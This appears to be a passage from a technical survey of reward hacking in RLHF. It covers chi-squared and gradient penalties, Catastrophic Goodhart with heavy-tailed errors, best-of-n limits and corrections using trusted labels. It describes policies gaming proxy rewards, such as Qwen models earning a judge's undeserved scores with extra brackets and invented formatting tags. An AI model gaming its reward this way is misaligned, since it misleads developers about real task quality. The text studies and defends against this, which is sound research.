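where W is the part of the goal that the proxy misses. Under the reference policy, W has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and does not correlate with P. If a new policy raises the average of P by g and changes the average of W by w, the goal reward changes by

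rg + √(1 − r²) w

The developer can measure g but not w. However, w cannot be large if the policy has stayed close to the reference policy. The relevant distance is the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = sum over options y of (π(y) − π₀(y))²/π₀(y)

In tasks with many steps, the options are pairs of a situation and an action, and the probabilities are how often each pair occurs. The change in the average of W is the sum of (π(y) − π₀(y))W(y). Each term is the product of (π(y) − π₀(y))/√π₀(y) and √π₀(y) W(y). The squares of the first factor add up to χ², and the squares of the second add up to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w is therefore between −√χ² and √χ², so

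goal gain ≥ rg − √(1 − r²) √χ²

For r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations, this guarantees a goal gain of about 0.26 at a divergence of 5. At a divergence of 9, the lower bound is −0.2, so the goal reward may have fallen.

This version is easy to derive but more cautious than it needs to be. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a different one:

goal gain ≥ (g − √(1 − r²) √χ²)/r

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improved on both. Because P and W do not correlate, raising P by g uses up g² of the divergence, which leaves only χ² − g² for changes in W:

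goal gain ≥ rg − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²)

The table shows all three limits for r = 0.8 and g = 2. A divergence of 4 is the smallest that allows a proxy gain of 2.

| Chi-squared divergence | Simple version | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 9 | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 11.1 | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | −0.80 | −0.50 | −0.48 |

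The two published versions reach zero at the same divergence, g²/(1 − r²), so they guarantee an improvement in the same cases and differ only in how large an improvement they guarantee.

A correlation is the cosine of an angle θ, so r = 0.8 corresponds to about 37 degrees. Dividing the last formula by r gives the proxy gain minus tan θ times √(χ² − g²), where the square root is the distance moved at right angles to the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues derived a penalty of the same form for their own measure of distance. Both methods penalize the policy for changes that do not raise the proxy, and the penalty increases with the assumed angle.

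The correlation limit also applies to quantilizers, which choose from the top fraction q of options and have a chi-squared divergence of 1/q − 1. Suppose proxy scores are normally distributed and r is 0.8. Choosing from the top sixth of options gives a proxy gain of 1.50 at a divergence of 5, which guarantees a goal gain of about 0.20. Choosing from the top tenth gives a proxy gain of 1.76 at a divergence of 9, and the guaranteed goal gain falls just below zero. If W were independent noise, the goal gains would be 1.20 and 1.40, so the stronger optimization would be better. The guaranteed gains are lower because they must hold even if W is lowest exactly where the proxy is highest.

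### How well the chi-squared penalty works

Laidlaw and colleagues turned their guarantee into a training method that maximizes the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². This penalty differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways.

The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy favours options that are rare under the reference policy. Suppose the policy makes an output 1,000 times as likely as the reference does. The KL divergence averages the log of this ratio, which is only 6.9 for this output, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio minus one, which is 999.

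The method also compares the situations that policies reach, while the usual penalty compares only their choices in each situation. One simulation involves insulin doses for diabetes patients, with treatment cost as the proxy and patient health as the goal. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in actions, but it can eventually push blood sugar far outside the healthy range. For a language model that gives a single response to each prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

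The table shows the median goal reward over five training runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Higher numbers are better.

| Task | Reference policy | No restraint | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
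| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

On every task, unrestrained optimization did worse than the reference policy and optimization with the chi-squared penalty did better. The chi-squared penalty's advantage over a KL penalty is clearest for insulin and tomatoes. For the language model, the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. On the pandemic task, training on the goal itself did far better than training with any of the penalties, which shows how much performance can be lost through restraint.

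These results depend on choosing each penalty's strength by its effect on the goal reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer could not do this in practice, because the goal reward is unknown. For the language model, the score from a larger reward model stood in for the goal reward, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

The theory's guarantee does not cover a policy that does something the reference policy never does. Laidlaw and colleagues also constructed cases in which some policy improves both the proxy and the goal, but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. A cautious developer would then have to keep the reference policy and give up the improvement.

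### Training against the worst possible goal

Liu and colleagues train the policy for the worst case. They consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy, and look for the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these functions. They solved for the least favourable function exactly, which turns the problem into maximizing the last formula above.

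They also designed a version for developers who know which features matter but not how much weight each should have. Knowing the features rules out many implausible rewards, so training can be less cautious. This version also shows which weights would hurt the policy most. Its advantage shrinks if the goal depends on features the developers didn't list.

On the tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues had used, the new method did better in the worst case. Its results on the actual goal were mixed:

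| Task | Reference policy | Chi-squared penalty | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The earlier method did better on three of the five tasks. This is unsurprising because a policy designed for the worst possible goal gives up some reward under the real one.

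For every task except the language model, Liu and colleagues report the worst-case reward at their chosen value of r. It is negative each time, whereas keeping the reference policy would have scored exactly zero. The theorem therefore did not guarantee that the trained policies were better, and the evidence that they were comes from checking the goal reward afterwards.

The choice of r made a large difference. On the tomato task, worst-case training reached a goal reward of 8.24 with r = 0.4, but only 0.13 with r = 0.1 and 0.16 with r = 0.7, far below the reference policy's 5.96. Assuming a weaker correlation should make training more cautious, so the failure at r = 0.1 probably comes from estimation error rather than a fault in the theorem. The method trains a separate network to estimate how much more often the new policy reaches each situation than the reference policy does. Liu and colleagues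 found that this network is unreliable for rare situations, where the penalty matters most, so the guarantee against target error can fail in practice.

### Shrinkage and hidden common causes

Ridge regression can also reduce target error if the error affects coefficients in the same pattern as noise. Janzing (2019) showed this in *Causal Regularization* for hidden common causes, which influence both the inputs and the outcome. For example, income may affect both what people eat and how healthy they are. Even unlimited data on diet and health would then give the wrong coefficients for predicting how a change in diet would affect health.

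In a simple version of Janzing's model, the inputs vary along one direction with variance u, and a hidden cause Z with variance 1 produces all of this variation. The input is then √u Z. If its true effect is α and the hidden cause also adds cZ to the outcome directly, then

outcome = α√u Z + cZ = (α + c/√u) × input

Regression finds α + c/√u instead of α. The error c/√u is largest where the inputs vary least.

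Suppose that c is equally likely to be positive or negative and has the same variance, C, in every direction. The error in a coefficient then has variance C/u, just as sampling noise has variance s²/v in ridge regression, so the same penalty works here. If the true coefficients have variance A, the penalty k = C/A minimizes the average squared error. This penalty does not depend on the number of examples, so the analyst should keep it even with unlimited data.

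Let u be 1 in one direction and 0.01 in the other, with C = 0.04 and both true coefficients equal to 1. Without a penalty, the expected squared errors are 0.04 and 4, as in the two-direction ridge example. A penalty of 0.04 reduces the total from 4.04 to about 0.84.

This works only if neither the hidden causes nor the true effects have a preferred direction relative to the variation in the inputs. Suppose the hidden cause acts only in the well-measured direction and raises that coefficient from 1 to 2, while the other coefficient is correct. The same penalty would keep 96% of the wrong coefficient and only 20% of the correct one, which raises the squared error from 1.00 to about 1.49. The labellers' preference for length could be an error of this kind.

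Held-out data contain the same error, so Janzing estimated the strength of the hidden causes from the regression itself. If the fitted coefficients are unusually large in directions where the inputs vary little, hidden causes are a likely explanation. The method gave reasonable results on simulated data and some real data. It relies on the assumption that neither the hidden causes nor the true effects favour particular directions, which the original data cannot confirm.

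### Finding a limit

The developer cannot learn anything about the angle or the correlation from proxy labels, and so needs some information about the goal to set a limit on either.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgement or another expensive way of measuring the true reward, which may take only a modest number of examples. Liu and colleagues describe how to estimate r, the correlation between proxy and goal scores, by drawing examples from the reference policy, scoring them on both, and calculating a confidence interval. If 100 independent examples give a correlation of 0.8, the standard 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. A cautious developer would use 0.72. For a proxy gain of 2, this lowers the largest divergence at which improvement is guaranteed from 11.1 to about 8.2. More goal scores would narrow the interval and allow the developer to relax the restraint.

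The experts' scores have to reflect the goal. If experts share the labellers' preference for length, their scores will agree with the proxy too often, and the developer will allow too much optimization. The examples must also be typical of the reference policy's outputs, since the guarantee depends on the correlation between the proxy and the goal on those outputs.

Quantilizers need a limit on the reference policy's harm, and establishing that limit takes much more data if the harm is rare. To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs less than once in 100,000 decisions, a developer would need about 300,000 independent decisions without a case of it. If the reference policy imitates people, records of human decisions may be extensive enough, but only for harms that someone would have noticed and recorded.

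## Where restraint fails and what corrects the target

Developers use a KL penalty hoping that the proxy stays accurate close to the reference policy. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score at a KL divergence close to zero, with no gain in the goal.

### Heavy-tailed errors

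A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Such a distribution produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution, which has light tails.

Suppose a response's score is its true value plus an error. The proof starts with a high threshold t and raises the probability of responses with errors above t to c/t, for some number c. Those errors average more than t, so the policy's average score rises by about c or more. The KL cost is roughly

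(c/t) × ln((c/t)/(chance of an error above t under the reference policy))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty falls toward zero as the threshold t rises. The table shows an example in which the chance of an error above t under the reference policy is 1/t³ and c = 10.

| Threshold t | Chance under the reference policy | New chance | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in average score |
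|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 14.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 15.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 15.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 15.0 |

A larger c gives a larger gain. With a threshold of a billion and a new chance of one in a million, the average score rises by 1,500 at a divergence of about 0.00005.

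If the errors were normal with a variance of 1, no policy could raise the average error by more than √(2 × KL). A divergence of 0.15 nats would then allow a gain of at most 0.55, and a gain of 15 would need at least 112.5 nats. If true values are light-tailed, a similar limit applies to them, so their average can barely change when the divergence is near zero. Almost all of the gain in the table is therefore error.

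A stricter KL limit does not help, because the policies that exploit these errors can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence reflects the change and is about 100,000 for the second row of the table.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a KL penalty of fixed strength, it is more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow without limit, which might still advance the goal. They worry more about training that holds the divergence near a target value, because a policy can then raise its score by making its rare errors more extreme and gains little from better responses. They base this part of their argument on a simplified model, not a proof.

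Selecting responses by score alone also fails when errors have heavy tails. Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and errors have the same heavy tail as before. Among responses that score above 10, the average true value is about 0.31. Above 30 it is 0.10, and above 300 it is 0.01, hardly better than a response chosen at random. A very high score almost always comes from a huge error, because huge errors are much more common than equally high true values.

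Optimization works much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true values. With a KL penalty of strength k, training multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(score/k). The score is the true value plus the error, so this factor splits into one part for each. Because the two are independent, the true values shift exactly as they would if the developer had trained on the goal itself. If the true values are normal with variance 1, their average rises by 1/k, which is 1 for k = 1 and 10 for k = 0.1. Weakening the penalty always helps in this case.

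### Which kind of error reward models have

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 responses written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores for the written responses were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random text. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous.

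Sampling cannot reveal errors much rarer than one in tens of thousands, so they also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03, a much smaller gain per nat than those in the table above. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the tests measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors.

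A bounded reward cannot have this problem, but adding bounds may create another. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a system that trades stocks. Profits really are heavy-tailed, so bounding the reward would remove the incentive to keep a huge loss from growing larger.

Light-tailed errors are also not enough without independence between the error and the true value. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are normal with variance 1. The error has variance 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average for every true value, and its errors are light-tailed. But nearly all extreme scores come from responses in the middle range, because only they have errors. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the average true value under ever stronger selection. A direct calculation gives 1, because within that range a response with a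 higher true value needs a smaller error to reach an extreme score. With either limit, stronger selection eventually stops raising the average true value.

The outcome can be worse than with no selection. If errors occurred only for true values between −2 and −1, the strongest selection would give a true value near −1, below the reference average of 0. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed light-tailed, but they cannot exclude the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors, which would also explain the fall.

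### A floor for every selection method

Choosing a better form of restraint can recover only part of what a flawed reward model loses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a lower limit on that loss. They consider a developer who can draw any number of responses from the reference policy and score them with the reward model, but who never sees the true reward. Two quantities matter:

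- e² is the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the reference policy.
- C measures how rarely the reference policy gives the good answers that the developer hopes to match. If those answers make up 1% of its responses, C is 100.

For any selection method and any C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there are cases in which the method falls short of the good answers by at least

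(1/4)√(Ce²)

With C = 100 and e² = 0.0004, the shortfall is 0.05 on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1.

A small example shows why computation cannot help. Suppose the reward model gives every response a score of 0.5. It is right about 99% of them, but the other 1% are either all worth 0.7 or all worth 0.3. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004 in both cases, and the developer cannot tell which case is real. Choosing from the 1% loses 0.2 if they are worth 0.3, and avoiding them loses 0.2 if they are worth 0.7. A method that chooses from them half the time loses 0.1 on average in either case. The general theorem has a smaller constant and covers any reference policy.

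This is a worst case, and many problems will be easier. But the floor depends only on the reward model's accuracy and the reference policy. It halves if e² falls to a quarter of its value, or if the reference policy gives good answers four times as often.

### Why best-of-n gets worse

Best-of-n can end up far above the floor. A larger n makes it more likely that the sample contains a good response, but also that it contains a bad one with a very high score. Suppose the reference policy gives three kinds of response:

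| Kind of response | Share | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.96% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 1% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Misleading | 0.04% | 0 | 1.0 |

Again C is 100 and e² is 0.0004. Best-of-n chooses a misleading response whenever the sample contains one.

| n | Chance of choosing a misleading response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.54 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.72 |
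| 300 | 11% | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 33% | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 0.02 |

Huang and colleagues proved a limit on the loss with the same two parts. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is C/n + √(ne²), up to constants and logarithms. The first part falls as n grows and the second rises. The best n depends on C and e², which vary by prompt and are usually unknown to the developer.

Their alternative separates the amount of computation from the amount of restraint. It aims for the policy that maximizes the average score minus k/2 times the chi-squared divergence, which is

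π(y) = π₀(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/k)

Here r(y) is the score, and λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method estimates λ from a sample of responses. It then draws responses one at a time, rejects any that score below λ, and accepts each of the others with probability proportional to (r(y) − λ)/k.

With k = 0.002 in the example, the cut-off is about 0.71. Good responses become 94 times as likely as under the reference policy and misleading ones 144 times as likely, so the method picks a good response 94% of the time and a misleading one 6%. The average true reward is 0.85, above the best result for best-of-n. The method takes about 144 draws on average to accept a response, and a larger budget does not make misleading responses more likely.

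The restraint still has to be about right. The average true reward is 0.69 with k ten times smaller and 0.58 with k ten times larger. Huang and colleagues proved that with the right k, the cautious method's loss is at most a constant times √(Ce²), which matches the floor up to a constant. Best-of-n has no such guarantee in general. If the reward model's typical error fell to an eighth, the bound on the cautious method's loss would also fall to an eighth, while the bound for best-of-n would fall only to about a quarter.

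In the experiments, a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, answered questions, and each of four reward models chose among up to 8,192 responses. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy on two sets of math problems, GSM8K (elementary school level) and MATH (harder).

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, cautious | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
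| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The cautious method, with k tuned for the best result, clearly helped with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, but many of the other differences are within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues suggest that best-of-n does well here because each answer is either right or wrong, and their theory also predicts that best-of-n comes close to the floor in that case. Changing the reward model made a much larger difference than changing the method.

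### When the reward model is too simple

A reward model may also be unable to represent the true reward, however much data it sees. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, worked out what this costs when a system learns from feedback over many rounds under a KL penalty. They add up each round's shortfall from the best policy under the same penalty. Let ζ be the largest error that the best available reward model makes on any prompt and response. In the simplest setting, where each round is a single choice, the total after T rounds is at most a constant times

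(1/k) × (complexity × ln T + Tζ²)

The complexity term depends on how varied the possible reward models are. Dividing by T makes the first part vanish as rounds accumulate, but the second part leaves a loss of ζ²/k per round, however long the system runs. With ζ = 0.1 and k = 0.5, this loss is 0.02. The error is squared because a slightly wrong reward moves the policy only slightly away from the best one, and small moves away from a maximum reduce the value only a little.

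A stronger penalty reduces this loss partly by lowering the standard used to measure it. When k is very large, the best penalized policy is almost the same as the reference policy, so a system that learned nothing would have almost no loss.

Hong and colleagues assume that the feedback is the true reward plus light-tailed noise. The lasting loss therefore comes from a reward model that is too simple, and a richer one could remove it. A richer model would not help if the feedback measured something other than the goal. The method also requires either a known value of ζ or an extra procedure that tries several values. Hong and colleagues leave heavy-tailed errors for future work.

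### Restraint without an anchor

Penalties based on distance from a reference policy also hold back useful changes. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a form of restraint that has no anchor. It maximizes

average proxy score − γ × |gradient|²

The gradient measures how quickly the average score changes as the model's weights change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training away from sharp peaks, where a slight change to the weights would make the score fall sharply. Ackermann and colleagues apply it with little compute by calculating the gradient, taking a small trial step along it and calculating it again. The difference between the two results shows how the gradient is changing.

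The argument for this penalty assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards, so if a proxy gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues proved that flat regions contain fewer such pairs, but only for policies that choose a continuous quantity with normally distributed noise. For language models, which choose discrete tokens, the evidence comes from experiments.

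In one of these, they trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K. The reward came either from a small language model that compared the response with the correct answer or from a program that checked the final answer and its format. The table shows accuracy on test questions.

| Restraint | 0.5 billion, model as judge | 1.5 billion, model as judge | 0.5 billion, program | 1.5 billion, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
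| None | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Before training, the smaller model scored 3.0% and the larger 37.5%. When trained on the judge's scores without restraint, they learned to get undeserved high scores by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Of the restraints, the gradient penalty worked best in every column of the results. But training on the program's checks with no restraint did better than training on the judge's scores with the best restraint, 52.1% against 41.0% for the smaller model and 72.9% against 67.8% for the larger.

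The gradient penalty also did better than a KL penalty when the score came from a reward model trained on preferences. Responses from a 3-billion-parameter model beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with the gradient penalty and 52.8% with the KL penalty. GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so this test could not detect target error.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour regions where the proxy is flat but wrong. A steady preference for longer responses could be an error of this kind, because it raises scores smoothly with length, without a sharp peak that the penalty would discourage.

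### Correcting the proxy with trusted labels

Removing target error requires new information about the goal. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how a small trusted sample can correct a large one that has only proxy labels. Suppose a developer wants to know the average quality of a policy's responses. A reward model can score a very large number of them, N, but experts have time to judge only n. Let f be the reward model's score for a response and Y the experts' judgement. The corrected estimate is

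(average of f over the N responses) + (average of Y − f over the n responses)

If the reward model overrates everything by 3 points, the first average is 3 points too high and the second subtracts 3. The same happens on average with any other error, because f appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is the average of Y. If the two samples are independent, the estimate has variance

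Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N

If n is 100 and Var(Y) is 1, the experts' judgements alone give an estimate with a variance of 0.01. If the reward model tracks those judgements well enough that Var(Y − f) is 0.2, the corrected estimate has a variance of about 0.002 when N is very large, and the correction adds no bias. Without the reward model, the developer would need 500 expert judgements to do as well.

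A poor reward model makes the estimate noisier but not biased. With Var(Y − f) = 1.5, the variance would be at least 0.015, worse than ignoring the reward model. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the scores an adjustable weight λ:

(average of Y over the n) + λ × (average of f over the N − average of f over the n)

With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the experts, and with λ = 1 it is the original correction. The method chooses λ from the data and is essentially never worse than either of these estimates. Like a shrinkage factor, λ controls how much the estimate relies on a noisy source, but a fixed λ adds no bias because the two averages of f have the same expected value.

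The correction adds variance. The uncorrected average of a very large number of scores has almost none, so if its error were below about 0.045 (the square root of 0.002), it would be closer to the truth on average than the corrected estimate. But without trusted labels, the developer would not know the error was that small.

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their confidence intervals, including those for regression coefficients, are valid whatever model makes the predictions. In the example of labellers who preferred long responses, the target weights were (3, 0), but unlimited preference data gave (3, 4). A sample of expert labels could provide an estimate of the −4 correction needed on length. If the corrected weights had a total variance of 1, their expected squared error would be 1 instead of 16, and four times as many expert labels would reduce it to about 0.25. The remaining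 error is sampling noise, so shrinkage works again. Multiplying the corrected weights by 0.9 would lower the error from 1 to 0.9, compared with 5.76 for the best shrinkage of the uncorrected weights.

The experts who label the trusted sample must judge what the developer actually wants, and the responses they judge must be a random sample of the same population as the rest. Checking the medical records of 100 people who answered the Facebook vaccine survey would have corrected false answers, but not the bias that arose because respondents were more likely to be vaccinated than other adults. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the estimate. A reward model trained on the same 100 expert judgements would match them too closely, so the correction would be too small.

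### Repeated relabelling

A correction estimated on one policy's responses may not hold after further training, because the responses change. Developers therefore often label new responses from the current policy during training and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate how much this helps.

In that formula, the gold score at distance d is d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and β is the coefficient for overoptimization. Suppose developers cover the same distance in m rounds, each of length d/m, and retrain the reward model before each one. Every round adds (d/m)(α − β ln(d/m)), so the total is

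d(α − β ln d) + βd ln m

Relabelling therefore adds βd ln m. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 8, the formula gives these scores:

| Rounds | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 3.56 |
| 4 | 5.78 |
| 8 | 8.00 |

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 2.22, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The term αd stays at 8 throughout, so relabelling does not reduce the loss from regressional failure, which Gao and colleagues link to α. If the proxy score rose by 1.5 per unit of distance while α was 1, that loss would be 4 at d = 8 for any number of rounds.

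The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. It also cannot hold for very short rounds, because the formula would give an unlimited gain.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated relabelling in simulations where a gold reward model supplied the labels. Overoptimization decreased from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. Restarting each round from the initial policy was the most reliable approach, though it left less room for optimization. The levelling off fits the logarithm in Gao and colleagues' formula, but restarting does not fit their assumption that distances add up.

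The labels had no target error by definition, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If human labellers prefer long responses, the reward model learns that preference more accurately with each round, on the responses the current policy produces. Correcting this requires some new labels from a better source, such as experts with enough time to check each response for accuracy.
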